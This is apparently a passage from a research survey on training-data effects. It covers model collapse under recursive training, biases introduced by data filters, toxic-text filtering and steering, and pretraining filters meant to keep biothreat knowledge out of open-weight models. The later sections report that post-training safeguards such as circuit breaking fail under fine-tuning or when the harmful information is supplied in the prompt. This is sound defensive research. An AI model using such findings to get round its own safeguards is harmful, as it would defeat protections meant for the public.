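Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, proved that with unbiased estimates and a fixed sample size, the variance falls to zero with probability 1, and that the expected distance from the original data grows without limit. Bias speeds up this process, and *Improving Fairness and Mitigating MADness in Generative Models* (2024) reports that removing bias from deep generative models slows their loss of variety.

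Increasing the sample size each generation can stop the collapse if the growth is fast enough. With the unbiased estimate, the logarithm of the variance typically falls by about 1/n per generation, so the total loss depends on the sum of 1/n over all generations. If the sample sizes are 100, 200, 300 and so on, this sum grows without limit and the variance still collapses, though slowly. If they are 100, 400, 900 and so on, the sum never exceeds 0.017, and the typical variance falls by less than 2 percent. Xu, He and Cheng (2025) proved in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* that, for a wider class of models with unbiased estimates, sample sizes must grow faster than linearly to prevent collapse.

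Rare items disappear in a similar way. Suppose one text in 10,000 mentions an old apple variety. A sample of 10,000 texts has a 37 percent chance of leaving it out. If that happens, a model that reproduces the sample's frequencies will never mention it, and neither will any later model in the loop. Shumailov and colleagues call this loss of rare material early collapse. In late collapse, the output bears little resemblance to the original data and is often far less varied.

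### Language models trained on their predecessors' text

Shumailov and colleagues tested repeated training on model output using OPT-125m, Meta's 125-million-parameter language model. They fine-tuned it (trained it further) on WikiText-2, a small set of Wikipedia articles, rather than pretraining it from scratch. For every block of 64 tokens in the training set, the fine-tuned model then generated the next 64, producing an artificial dataset of the same size to train the next generation.

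Fine-tuning lowered the first model's perplexity on real text from 115 to 34. When later generations received no real data, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. It rose only slightly when each generation also trained on a random 10 percent of the original data. Even the models without real data stayed well below 115, so they learned something about Wikipedia text from their predecessors.

The damage is more obvious in the samples. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with muddled but relevant sentences about churches. The ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Later generations mostly produced text that was likely under the first model, along with some that it would almost never have produced. Penalising repeated phrases made the models worse, doubling their perplexity.

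These runs show that a language model can collapse within ten generations, but several choices probably sped up the collapse. The model and dataset were small, and the text was generated with beam search, which favors likely continuations and so produces less varied text than random sampling.

The paper's argument that collapse is inevitable also covers only one kind of loop. It describes the data for the next generation as a mixture

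p_(i+1) = α × (new model's output) + β × (previous generation's data) + γ × (original data)

and the proofs set β and γ to zero, so each generation learns only from the latest model. The article first printed the wrong pair of symbols, which Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2025), in *Author Correction*, put right. The proofs therefore do not apply to the experiment that kept 10 percent of the real data.

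### Image models with and without new photos

In *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) trained every generation of models from scratch and compared three ways of supplying real data. They used StyleGAN2, an image generator, with 70,000 photos of faces, and a diffusion model with 60,000 handwritten digits. They measured quality by how closely the generated images resembled real ones, and variety by how much of the range of real images the generator covered.

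| Data for each later generation | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Only generated images | 70,000 generated faces | Quality and variety fell clearly within five generations |
| The original real images plus generated ones | All 70,000 real faces, plus 70,000 more generated faces each time | The same losses over about six generations, but slower |
| New real images plus generated ones | 2,000 new real digits and 2,000 generated digits | The distance from real images settled at a stable level |

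The generated faces developed a faint cross-hatched pattern, which grew stronger with each generation because each model learned the previous model's flaw as if it were part of a face. The ten clusters of generated digit images drifted and merged, and the digits were illegible by the tenth generation.

Most generators have a setting that favours typical images, because people prefer them. With this setting, the digits stayed legible but lost variety faster. A developer who checks only the quality of individual images could therefore miss a collapse.

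With new real data, later generations ended up equally good whether the first model had learned from many digits or few. In simulations with Gaussians, a moderate amount of synthetic data improved the final model because it contained information from real data that earlier generations had seen. Too much synthetic data made the model worse, and the limit was lower when the generator favoured typical output. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) likewise concludes that the safe share of synthetic data depends on the task.

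### Adding synthetic data to the real data

Older web pages remain online when a new model is released. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argue that researchers should therefore study loops in which data accumulate, with each generation training on the original data and everything generated since.

They compared accumulation with replacement in linear regression, building on earlier work by Dohmatob and colleagues. The true relationship is y = x · w* + noise, where x has d features and the noise has variance σ². The first model estimates w* from T real examples. Each fitted model then produces T new labels, with fresh noise, for its successors. If these replace the earlier data, the expected test error after n generations is

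error = σ²d / (T − d − 1) × n

Each generation adds its own estimation error to what it inherits, so the total grows in proportion to n. If the data accumulate, the error is

error = σ²d / (T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The newest batch makes up 1/i of generation i's training data. Noise in that batch shifts the estimate by 1/i as much as it would if the model trained on that batch alone, and contributes 1/i² as much squared error. The sum of these 1/i² factors never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, however many generations are trained.

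Accumulation also gives later models more data, which could explain the difference. To check this, the researchers considered a loop in which generation i trains on i × T examples that all come from the latest model. The error then grows with 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which is slow but has no upper limit. This example uses d = 10, T = 111 and σ² = 1, and adds the error from an equal number of real examples for comparison:

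| Training data | Error after 1 generation | After 10 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced each time | 0.10 | 1.00 | 10.0 |
| Replaced, with a growing synthetic dataset | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| Accumulated | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Accumulated, all real | 0.10 | 0.009 | 0.0009 |

Accumulating data keeps the error from growing without bound, but the added synthetic examples are less useful than real ones. The hundredth model trains on a hundred times as much data as the first, yet its error is 64 percent higher.

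Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, showed that accumulating data also avoids collapse for maximum-likelihood models in general, under standard statistical assumptions, even as the share of real data shrinks towards zero. They also constructed cases outside those assumptions in which collapse happens arbitrarily fast even though the original data remain in the training set.

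Gerstgrasser and colleagues then trained small language models on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories with 470 million tokens. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote these stories, so the "real" data in this experiment are themselves synthetic. Each generation started from scratch and made one pass through its data. The table gives the validation loss on the original stories:

| Model | First generation | Fourth, accumulated | Fourth, replaced | Tenth, replaced |
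|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| The same, favouring likely words | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
| Llama 2, 12 million | 2.06 | 1.94 | 2.72 | – |
| Llama 2, 42 million | 1.90 | 1.76 | 2.52 | – |
| Llama 2, 126 million | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | – |

Accumulation lowered the loss in every case, while replacement raised it. The second row supports the suspicion that Shumailov and colleagues' use of beam search sped up the collapse they observed, since replacement raised the loss several times more when the generator stuck to likely words. When the smallest model trained on a growing but fully synthetic dataset, its fourth-generation loss was 2.18, between its results for accumulation and replacement.

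Part of the improvement from accumulation comes from longer training, because one pass through four times as much data takes four times as many steps. In a test with a fifth of the stories, the first model had a loss of 2.56. Adding three generated sets lowered the loss to 2.28 in the fourth generation, while training the first model for three passes through the real stories lowered it to 1.99. The synthetic stories did no harm in this test, but adding them reduced the loss less than repeating the real ones did.

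Results for other kinds of data were mostly similar. When data accumulated, diffusion models of molecules kept a stable loss over eight generations, but variational autoencoders, a type of image model, still got slowly worse at generating faces. They kept the main differences between people but rarely generated details such as glasses. When new data replaced the old, they ended up producing a single face.

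### A small share of synthetic data

A bounded error may still be higher than necessary. Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) introduced the term strong model collapse for cases where even a small fixed share of synthetic data stops a model from improving as its dataset grows. Li and Zou (2026), in *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, derived the same effect for models that learn step by step, as neural networks do.

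Suppose each extra hour of sunshine adds 2 grams to an apple, but a faulty generator's labels imply 1.5 grams. If 10 percent of the training examples carry the generator's labels, the fitted value settles at

0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 1.95

A larger dataset with the same mix makes the model more certain of 1.95 but brings it no closer to 2. In general, the squared error has a floor of the order of

p² × δ²

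where p is the synthetic share and δ the difference between the generator's relationship and the true one. With p = 0.1, the floor is only about 1 percent of the generator's own squared error.

The result assumes that the synthetic share stays fixed as the dataset grows and that the generator's errors do not change. It also assumes that real and synthetic examples have the same distribution of inputs, differ only in their labels, and are mixed in random order during training. The model is linear. There is only one round of generation, so this form of collapse does not require repeatedly training models on the output of earlier ones.

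The floor matters most when real data are plentiful. In a simplified calculation with 100 features, noise variance 1 and δ² = 0.09, the error is about 100 divided by the number of examples, plus the floor:

| Real examples | Error with real data only | Error after adding half as many synthetic examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.100 | 0.077 |
| 100,000 | 0.001 | 0.011 |

The same generator helps in the first case and makes the error about ten times larger in the second. This is one way to reconcile strong collapse with the gains Kang and colleagues measured when a third of the text was rephrased, because their budgets were finite. A rephrased page may also stay closer to the truth than a label from a faulty model.

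Li and Zou proved that a model can avoid the floor by training on synthetic examples first and real ones afterwards, because the second stage gradually corrects what it learned in the first. Whether it outperforms a model trained on the real examples alone depends on the quality of the synthetic data. Their analysis also suggests that mixing the two kinds of data during training may harm larger models more than smaller ones.

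### What counts as collapse

Part of the dispute is over what "model collapse" means. Alemohammad and colleagues concluded that keeping the original photos "only delays the inevitable degradation" of later models. Gerstgrasser and colleagues looked at the same curves for faces and saw the error levelling off, which they count as avoiding collapse. They found at least four meanings of the term in the literature: error that grows without limit, output that shrinks to one or a few types, output that becomes random, and flaws that each generation amplifies.

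The regression with accumulating data has an exact formula, so it shows how much the verdict depends on the definition:

| Definition of collapse | Does the regression with accumulated data collapse? |
|---|---|
| The error grows without limit (Gerstgrasser and colleagues) | No, it stays below 1.65 times its starting value |
| The distance from the real data grows with each generation (Alemohammad and colleagues) | Yes, by ever smaller amounts |
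| The final error is higher than the first model's | Yes, by 64 percent |
| More data cannot bring the error down to zero (strong collapse) | No, if every batch grows, including the real one |

The third definition is usually the most useful to a developer because it compares continuing the loop with stopping after the first model. It can still be too lenient, since the developer might have used the same compute to train on more real data.

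### When repeated training improves a model

Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026), in *From Collapse to Improvement*, asked when later generations can be better than the first. In their main model, a simple language model learns the probabilities of the possible next words in a fixed context. The data for generation t contain n_t words. A share α_t comes from new human text and the rest from the previous model, and the learner cannot tell them apart. If R_t is the expected squared error of the estimated probabilities, then

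R_t = (n₀/n_t) × R₀ + ((n_t − 1)/n_t) × (1 − α_t)² × R_(t−1)

The first term is the sampling error of the current dataset, and the second is the error inherited from the previous model. New human text reduces the inherited part. If the sample size n and the share α never change, the error settles at

R∞ = R₀ / (1 − ((n − 1)/n) × (1 − α)²)

For n = 1,000, this gives:

| Share of new human text | Long-run error, relative to the first model's |
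|---|---|
| None | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 334 |
| 1% | 48 |
| 10% | 5.2 |
| 50% | 1.3 |
| 100% | 1 |

Later models can therefore beat the first only if the sample size grows. With any constant, nonzero share of new human text, the error falls to zero as the sample size increases without limit. The share can even shrink over time, provided it shrinks slowly enough. For example, a share proportional to 1/t works if the sample size grows in proportion to t².

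Strong collapse does not occur here because the generator keeps improving. Each new model learns from more human text than the last, so the synthetic part of the next dataset contains smaller errors. In the analysis by Li and Zou, the generator never changes. An improving generator is the more realistic assumption if newer models replace old ones as the source of web text, but pages generated by old models also stay online.

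Bakshi and Chakraborty also proved that a single round of retraining cannot improve the estimate without new information about the true distribution. Accumulating a model's own output can limit the damage, but in the setting they studied it does not improve the estimate.

### One real example per generation

*Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025 preprint; published in *Physical Review Letters*, 2026) analyses exponential families, a large class of simple statistical models that includes the Gaussian. When trained by maximum likelihood on only their own output, the models ended up producing only a few different outputs, the most extreme form of collapse. In several of these models, adding one outside example to every generation prevented this, even when the number of generated examples grew without limit.

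King's College London's news release *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026) presents one data point as sufficient "in all cases". The preprint qualifies this, noting that the effect depends on the model and the source of the outside data. The loop also needs a new outside example in every generation, not just one in total.

Nor does avoiding complete collapse make the model accurate. One of the cases in the study is the Poisson distribution, which describes counts such as the number of apples on a branch. If the true mean is 5 and each generation includes m real counts, the fitted mean keeps wandering around 5 with a variance of

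5 / (2m)

With one real count per generation, the standard deviation is about 1.6. However many generated counts the loop includes, its estimate is only as accurate as one from two real counts. The model by Bakshi and Chakraborty gives a similar result. With one human word per thousand, the error is 334 times the first model's.

Prior assumptions built into the training method can also prevent collapse in some of these models, though not in the Poisson case. Jangjoo and colleagues caution that large neural networks have far more parameters relative to their data than the models they studied.

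### Selection by an outside check

A developer could try to remove generated text before training. Bakshi and Chakraborty worked out the effect of a classifier that wrongly rejects a share e₁ of the human text and wrongly accepts a share e₂ of the generated text. The human share after filtering is

α′ = α(1 − e₁) / (α(1 − e₁) + (1 − α)e₂)

If α is 10 percent, e₁ is 0.1 and e₂ is 0.2, the human share rises to 33 percent, but only 27 percent of the text is left. Putting both numbers into their formula for the error, with 1,000 words per generation before filtering, gives:

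| Filter | Human share | Words left | Long-run error | Long-run error if topped up to 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 1,000 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Imperfect | 33% | 270 | 6.6 | 1.8 |
| Perfect | 100% | 100 | 10 | 1 |

If no more text can be collected, even a perfect filter nearly doubles the error, because it removes generated words that still carry information from earlier human text. Filtering greatly reduces the error when there is enough new text to replace what is removed. The calculation assumes that the generator samples faithfully from what it has learned. Real generators often oversample typical output, which makes their text less useful and strengthens the case for filtering.

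Filtering also becomes harder as generators improve. The two error rates of any classifier add up to at least 1 − TV, where TV measures how much generated text differs from human text on a scale from 0 to 1. The imperfect filter in the table is therefore possible only if TV is at least 0.7, which would be true only of a poor generator.

Checking whether the text is correct, rather than who wrote it, avoids this problem. Suppose a model solves 70 percent of the mathematics problems it is given, and a separate checker accepts 90 percent of the correct solutions and 10 percent of the wrong ones. Among the accepted solutions, 0.63 / (0.63 + 0.03), or 95 percent, are correct. A new model trained on them can learn from better data than its predecessor produced, because the checker adds information that the predecessor lacked.

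*Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) lists such verifiers, along with new real data, among the methods that prevented degradation in earlier studies. *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training* (2024) develops a theory for a related approach, in which a program corrects generated examples before reuse, and tests the approach on images and human movement. But checking individual examples does not protect variety. If the model never solves a certain kind of problem, the checker has no correct solutions of that kind to accept, and the next generation will be trained on none.

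## What filters discard, and what happens when harmful text is removed

A filter can make a training set less varied if it rejects some people's writing, or some kinds of image, more often than others. Audits of several widely used filters have found such differences in rejection rates. Far fewer researchers have trained models to test how losing this data affects them.

### C4's word blocklist

One of C4's rules deletes any page that contains a word from a list of obscene and offensive terms. The list was written to keep such words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compares versions of C4 with and without this rule. The rule removes 30 million of 395 million pages (8 percent) but 42 billion of 198 billion tokens (21 percent). On average, the removed pages are more than three times as long as the others,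 probably because a long page has more chances to contain a listed word.

The researchers sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Sixteen clusters, containing 31 percent of these pages, were largely sexual. Others covered science, medicine, law and politics.

They also estimated the dialect of each page with a model trained on tweets from known places in the United States:

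| Dialect of English | Pages removed by the blocklist |
|---|---|
| African American | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

Despite the large difference in rates, the blocklist is not the main reason that C4 contains so little African American English. The dialect makes up 0.07 percent of the remaining pages, and restoring the removed pages would raise this only to about 0.11 percent. Most of the shortage must arise earlier, from what the crawler finds or what the language check rejects. The dialect model may also miss some African American English, since people write web pages more formally than tweets.

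Of the identity terms tested, those for sexual orientations were the most strongly associated with removal. In a sample of 50 removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", most were of the kind the rule targets, but Dodge and colleagues judged 22 percent of the "lesbian" pages and 36 percent of the "gay" pages to be inoffensive or not sexual. Several of these were about same-sex marriage or dating.

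### Whose writing a quality classifier prefers

Gururangan, Card and colleagues (*Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, 2022) rebuilt the quality classifier used for GPT-3, which learned to distinguish books, Wikipedia and pages popular on Reddit from ordinary web text. They applied it to 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers. The articles share a genre, and census data describe the area around each school.

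Articles from larger schools and from richer, more educated and more urban areas scored higher. Each factor had a small effect when the others were held constant. The average score rose by one percentage point with any one of these changes:

- 14 percentage points more of the county's population living in urban areas
- 17 points more adults with a university degree
- a doubling of home values
- a quadrupling of school size

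The fitted model predicts a score about 9 points higher for one school than for another if its county is 70 points more urban, its neighbourhood's share of graduates is 34 points higher, and homes in the neighbourhood are worth four times as much. But all the factors together explain only 14 percent of the variation between schools.

Subject and style mattered more. Among opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points.

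The scores also corresponded poorly to other measures of quality. They did not differ detectably between articles from factually reliable and unreliable news sites. For essays from an English proficiency exam, the classifier's scores were only weakly correlated with the examiners' grades (0.12), but the question the essay answered strongly predicted its score. Among books that had won a Pulitzer Prize, poetry and plays scored lower than non-fiction. These results fit the later finding by Nait Saada and colleagues that such scores track style and subject more than general quality.

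GPT-3's developers kept some low-scoring pages. A strict cut-off would turn the same differences in score into larger differences in what remains.

### Which images the CLIP score keeps

*Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) ran DataComp's CLIP-score filter on the smallest pool and calculated pass rates for different groups. The overall pass rate was 30 percent.

The largest differences were between languages. Pairs with English captions made up 36 percent of the pool, and 48 percent of them passed, which raised their share to about 57 percent after filtering. This is unsurprising, because OpenAI trained the CLIP model on English captions. Pairs from websites in Western countries also passed more often than others. Among English captions alone, this gap was smaller and did not always appear.

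Hong and colleagues used face-analysis software to estimate gender and age in 11,000 pictures that each showed one face. There were 42 percent more pictures of men than of women before filtering and 64 percent more afterwards. They call this exclusion amplification, because the filter removes a larger share of a group that was already under-represented. Captions with words such as "lesbian" or "transgender" also passed less often than captions with other identity terms, although nobody had trained CLIP to detect offensive text.

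The pattern does not hold for every group. The researchers used CLIP's embeddings to sort faces by their similarity to photos of people who had reported their own race. Two-thirds of the faces fell into the White group, but pictures in the Black and Latino groups passed the filter more often than those in the White group. Only pictures in the Asian group passed less often.

Stock-photo websites had by far the highest pass rate of any category, perhaps because their captions are written to describe the picture. Many of these sites sell licences for their images, so the filter favours material whose owners may object to its use. The filter also kept about a quarter of the image-caption pairs from websites that a web-security company had classed as pornographic, violent or extremist. These pairs had already passed DataComp's filter for explicit material, so neither filter reliably removes harmful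 material.

Audits like these don't establish what causes a difference between groups. If websites about one group have vaguer alt-text, even a neutral caption filter would reject more of their image-text pairs. The audits also rely on other models to label gender, race and dialect, and those models make errors.

An audit also cannot show how filtering affects the trained model. That requires training models with and without the removed pages and comparing them. Dodge and colleagues expect models trained on C4 to perform poorly on text by and about the groups whose pages the blocklist removes. This is plausible, but a model might learn enough about a dialect from the remaining pages, or might do badly even if the removed pages were restored.

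### Trained models and the rest of the world

Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024), in *No Filter*, ran such a comparison for the common practice of keeping only English captions. They trained SigLIP models, which are similar to CLIP, on 10 billion image-text pairs each. One version used only pairs with English captions, another used pairs in all languages, and a third used the same worldwide pairs with captions machine-translated into English. They trained each version three times with different random seeds. The table shows average accuracy in percent:

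| Test | English only | Worldwide | Worldwide, translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household objects in 63 countries (Dollar Street) | 48.5 | 48.8 | 50.0 |
| Landmarks in 84 countries | 43.8 | 46.2 | 49.5 |
| Everyday objects from six world regions | 91.8 | 92.0 | 92.8 |
| Concepts chosen by speakers of five languages | 68.3 | 69.1 | 70.0 |
| ImageNet | 70.4 | 66.8 | 68.2 |
| Finding the caption for a photo (COCO) | 59.3 | 55.8 | 54.0 |

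The English-only model mistook the Milad Tower in Tehran for the CN Tower in Toronto, while the model trained on worldwide data recognised it. On photos of household objects, the English-only model's accuracy was 29.9 percent for the poorest homes and 62.4 percent for the richest, a gap of 32.5 points. Training on translated worldwide data reduced the gap to 27.4 points.

The English-only model did better on ImageNet and COCO, which consist mostly of photos from Western countries. Many developers choose filters by these benchmarks, and they would keep the English-only rule without noticing that it worsens performance elsewhere. However, much of the gain from dropping the rule depended on translation. Without translation, the improvement on household objects was within the range of random variation.

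Pouget and colleagues recommend pretraining on worldwide data and then training briefly on English pairs. Models trained this way matched or beat the English-only models on the Western benchmarks and still did better on the others. Models pretrained only on English pairs remained behind on the worldwide tests even after further training on worldwide data.

*Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025) varied the number of distinct pairs instead. These are the results for its largest model after 100 billion training examples, counting repeats:

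| Distinct pairs | ImageNet (percent) | Finding the caption for a photo (percent) | Telling where a household photo comes from (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 70.4 | 51.4 | 35.4 |
| 10 billion | 74.4 | 58.0 | 40.9 |
| 100 billion | 75.1 | 57.5 | 46.3 |

Going from 10 to 100 billion pairs made almost no difference on the two Western benchmarks but added 5.4 points on the geographic test. The model using the largest set was already ahead by 35.2 to 29.4 after only 3 billion examples, when neither model had needed to repeat a pair. The gain therefore cannot come only from a huge collection containing enough of the rare pictures from less-photographed places. The two sets may also differ in their make-up. The study supports the idea that standard benchmarks miss gains in geographic coverage, but it is weaker evidence that the number of pairs causes those gains.

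### How a safety filter changed the people in DALL-E 2's pictures

OpenAI found a similar side effect when it removed violent and sexual images from the training data of its image generator DALL-E 2. When asked for pictures of a chief executive, a model trained on the unfiltered data produced more pictures of men than of women, while one trained on the filtered data produced almost only pictures of men.

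The researchers traced this to the images the filters had removed. Filtering had made the word "woman" 14 percent less frequent in the captions, and "man" only 6 percent less frequent. They suggested that the original data showed women in sexualised contexts more often, and that the classifiers used as filters might also be biased.

They did not loosen the filters. Instead, they gave more weight to the kinds of image that the filters had made rarer. They trained another classifier to estimate the probability p that an image came from the unfiltered set rather than the filtered one, and weighted each remaining image during training by

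w = p / (1 − p)

Suppose the original data had 100 pictures of women and 100 of men, and the filters left 86 of the women and 94 of the men. A picture of a woman then has p = 100/186 and a weight of 1.16, while a picture of a man has p = 100/194 and a weight of 1.06. With these weights, each group again counts as 100 pictures. With the real weights, both words came within about 1 percent of their original frequency.

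This remedy works for any group the classifier can recognise, even one that nobody has named. But the filter must leave some examples, because reweighting cannot restore a kind of picture that has been removed entirely. Word counts in captions are also only a rough measure of who appears in the images.

### Removing toxic text

Some developers also remove toxic text, meaning insults, threats, obscenity and attacks on identity groups. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) tested how this affects 1.5-billion-parameter models. They started with C4 without its word blocklist. They then scored documents with Perspective API, a classifier that estimates from 0 to 1 how likely a text is to be toxic, and removed those above a threshold.

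The table shows changes relative to a model trained on all the text. Toxic output is the share of the model's continuations that Perspective API rated as toxic. For the other two measures, the researchers first fine-tuned each model on the task.

| Documents removed | Text kept | Toxic output | Recognising toxic text | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score above 0.95 | 98% | 0.0% | −0.7% | +0.2% |
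| Score above 0.9 | 95% | −9.0% | −0.9% | −0.7% |
| Score above 0.7 | 86% | −23.8% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| Score above 0.5 | 76% | −35.0% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| Score above 0.3 | 61% | −52.1% | −5.2% | −2.7% |
| Any word on C4's blocklist | 79% | −25.6% | −1.8% | – |
| The least toxic documents | 92% | +15.6% | +1.4% | +1.7% |

Stricter filters made the models less toxic but also worse at recognising toxicity, which matters for a model that will moderate online comments. C4's blocklist reduced toxic output about as much as the classifier with a threshold of 0.7, but discarded 21 percent of the text, compared with 14 percent for the classifier. The same classifier, Perspective API, was used both to filter the text and to measure the toxicity of the models' output, so the table may overstate the benefit. A filtered model could still write abuse that the classifier fails to detect.

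The researchers caution that question answering may have suffered simply because less text was left. However, question answering improved by 0.7 percent when a quality filter in the same study kept only 46 percent of the text, which gives some reason to doubt this explanation. Removing toxic documents may hurt performance more because they are not necessarily badly written. Books, for example, had more profanity and sexual content than other sources but also some of the highest quality scores.

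The quality filters increased toxic output by 7 to 11 percent. A developer who chooses a quality filter by benchmark scores could therefore make a model more toxic without intending to.

### Keeping toxic text to make correction easier

Most people use a model only after its developer has trained it further to behave well. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* that including some toxic text in pretraining makes this later training more effective. They trained 1-billion-parameter models, each on the same amount of C4 text (about 20 billion tokens) plus a varying amount of text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. The 4chan text made up between 0 and 25 percent of each model's training data.

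They then corrected the models in several ways. The most effective was steering, which changes a model's internal activations while it writes:

1. Train a simple classifier on each attention head's activations to separate toxic from harmless text.
2. Choose the 30 heads where this works best.
3. As the model writes, shift the activations of those heads away from the toxic side.

The table gives the toxicity of the models' output on a scale from 0 to 100, with the loss on ordinary web text in brackets:

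| Correction | C4 only | With 10 percent 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 (2.60) | 49.5 (2.62) |
| An instruction to avoid toxic language | 32.1 (2.62) | 29.1 (2.62) |
| Training on preferred answers (DPO) | 38.9 (2.71) | 27.5 (2.73) |
| Weak steering | 36.3 (2.63) | 16.3 (2.65) |
| Strong steering | 19.8 (2.88) | 2.6 (3.23) |

Without correction, the model trained partly on 4chan text was more toxic than the model trained on C4 alone, consistent with the results of Longpre and colleagues. With every kind of correction, it was less toxic than the C4-only model. The benefit was greatest when 4chan text made up about 10 percent of the training data and shrank at higher proportions.

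The proposed explanation starts from the idea that a model represents each concept as a direction in its activations. It has more concepts than dimensions, so the directions overlap. The researchers define the entanglement of concept i as its largest overlap with any other concept:

E_i = max over j ≠ i of |v_i · v_j|

where each v is a direction of length 1. If a concept is rare in the training data, its direction may overlap heavily with that of something unrelated, and suppressing one then disturbs the other. In a tiny model trained on artificial sequences, the entanglement of a rare pattern fell as the researchers added examples of it. In the 1-billion-parameter models, classifiers separated toxic from harmless text slightly better after training on 4chan.

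The losses in the table do not fit this explanation perfectly. If training on 4chan data made toxicity easier to isolate, steering should do less damage to other text, but strong steering raised the loss by 0.61 in the model trained with 4chan data and by only 0.28 in the model trained without it. Comparing the models at similar toxicity gives stronger support for including 4chan data. Weak steering lowered the 4chan model's toxicity score to 16.3 with hardly any rise in loss, while the other model needed strong steering to reach 19.8.

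The result comes from small models and an extreme source of toxic text. It also depends on the steering, and anyone who downloads the model and switches the steering off gets the more toxic version.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

This weakness matters more for dangerous knowledge, because users of open-weight models can retrain them. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that never learned certain biology would be harder to misuse. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each, some with text related to biological threats and some without it.

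The filter first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list that a language model had compiled from scientific papers. The strict version removed every flagged document, which was 8.42 percent of documents in pretraining and 9.36 percent in a shorter final stage. In a looser version, a classifier reviewed the documents flagged in the final stage and restored about half of them. Filtering used less than 1 percent as much compute as training.

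The researchers measured the effect with a public set of harmless multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent on this test, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model never sees the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance.

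They found no loss of ability outside biology on tests of academic knowledge, common sense and reading. Other losses are possible, because the filter was deliberately broad and removed some harmless scientific documents.

The filtered models also resisted retraining. After the researchers fine-tuned them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text about the removed subjects, the models still had not matched the unfiltered one. Safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps. Circuit breaking, one of the strongest, disrupts a model's internal processing of text on a forbidden subject. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly made it stop working, but had no such effect on the filtered models.

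O'Brien and colleagues concede that 305 million tokens of fine-tuning is not much, since anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands more. They expect good training text to be harder to obtain than compute. The proxy questions and accompanying documents cost over $200,000 to create.

Filtering did not stop models from using harmful information supplied in the prompt. In a test with 1,000 questions, the filtered models answered well if they were given a passage containing the answer, as they might be by a search tool. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model prevented this, but no combination of defenses held up when the model was both fine-tuned and given a passage. A company that keeps its model's weights private could make use of this limit by giving only trusted users access to a database of sensitive material.

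The researchers also tried adding synthetic documents with false information about the removed subjects. This did not clearly improve on filtering and often raised scores on the proxy test. The researchers suspect that the documents gave the models enough exposure to the subjects to improve their guesses.

O'Brien and colleagues' success in filtering out specialist knowledge seems to conflict with the case for keeping toxic text, but they suggest that the two kinds of harm differ. Specialist facts come from a small share of documents, and a model cannot easily work them out without those documents. Rudeness, or a willingness to help with a harmful request, requires no precise knowledge and can emerge from ordinary text. To support this explanation, they tested models that another team had trained on data filtered for generally harmful content. These models did not consistently resist fine-tuning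 better than models trained on unfiltered data. The explanation is plausible, but nobody has yet tested both kinds of filtering on the same model and data.

Rathi and Radford (2026) note in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that unwanted passages often sit inside harmless documents, so removing whole documents discards too much. They filter individual tokens instead. In their experiments with models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, filtering reduced ability in the targeted subject more in larger models, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026). That study examines filtering in models trained on biological sequences, some of whose developers already leave out viral data as a precaution.

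In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) pretrain a model on filtered data and regularly insert steps that train it to predict text on the unwanted subject worse, using medical knowledge as a test case. A 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning on medical papers to match an unfiltered model's loss on such papers as a model trained with filtering alone. Stronger suppression also raised the loss on text the model was supposed to learn, though this trade-off improved with model size. The added resistance would hinder legitimate fine-tuning on the same subject too, so a developer would have to decide before pretraining which knowledge nobody should be able to restore easily.

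## Do small experiments predict large models?

Researchers have tested most filters, deduplication methods and synthetic datasets on models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Developers then apply the results to much larger models. The 17.1-trillion-token dataset by Liang, for example, was tested on models of up to 2.9 billion parameters, but it has enough text to train a model with 855 billion parameters at 20 tokens per parameter.

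Researchers test data choices on small models because training a large model for each choice would take too much compute. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOPs to train its 405-billion-parameter model once.

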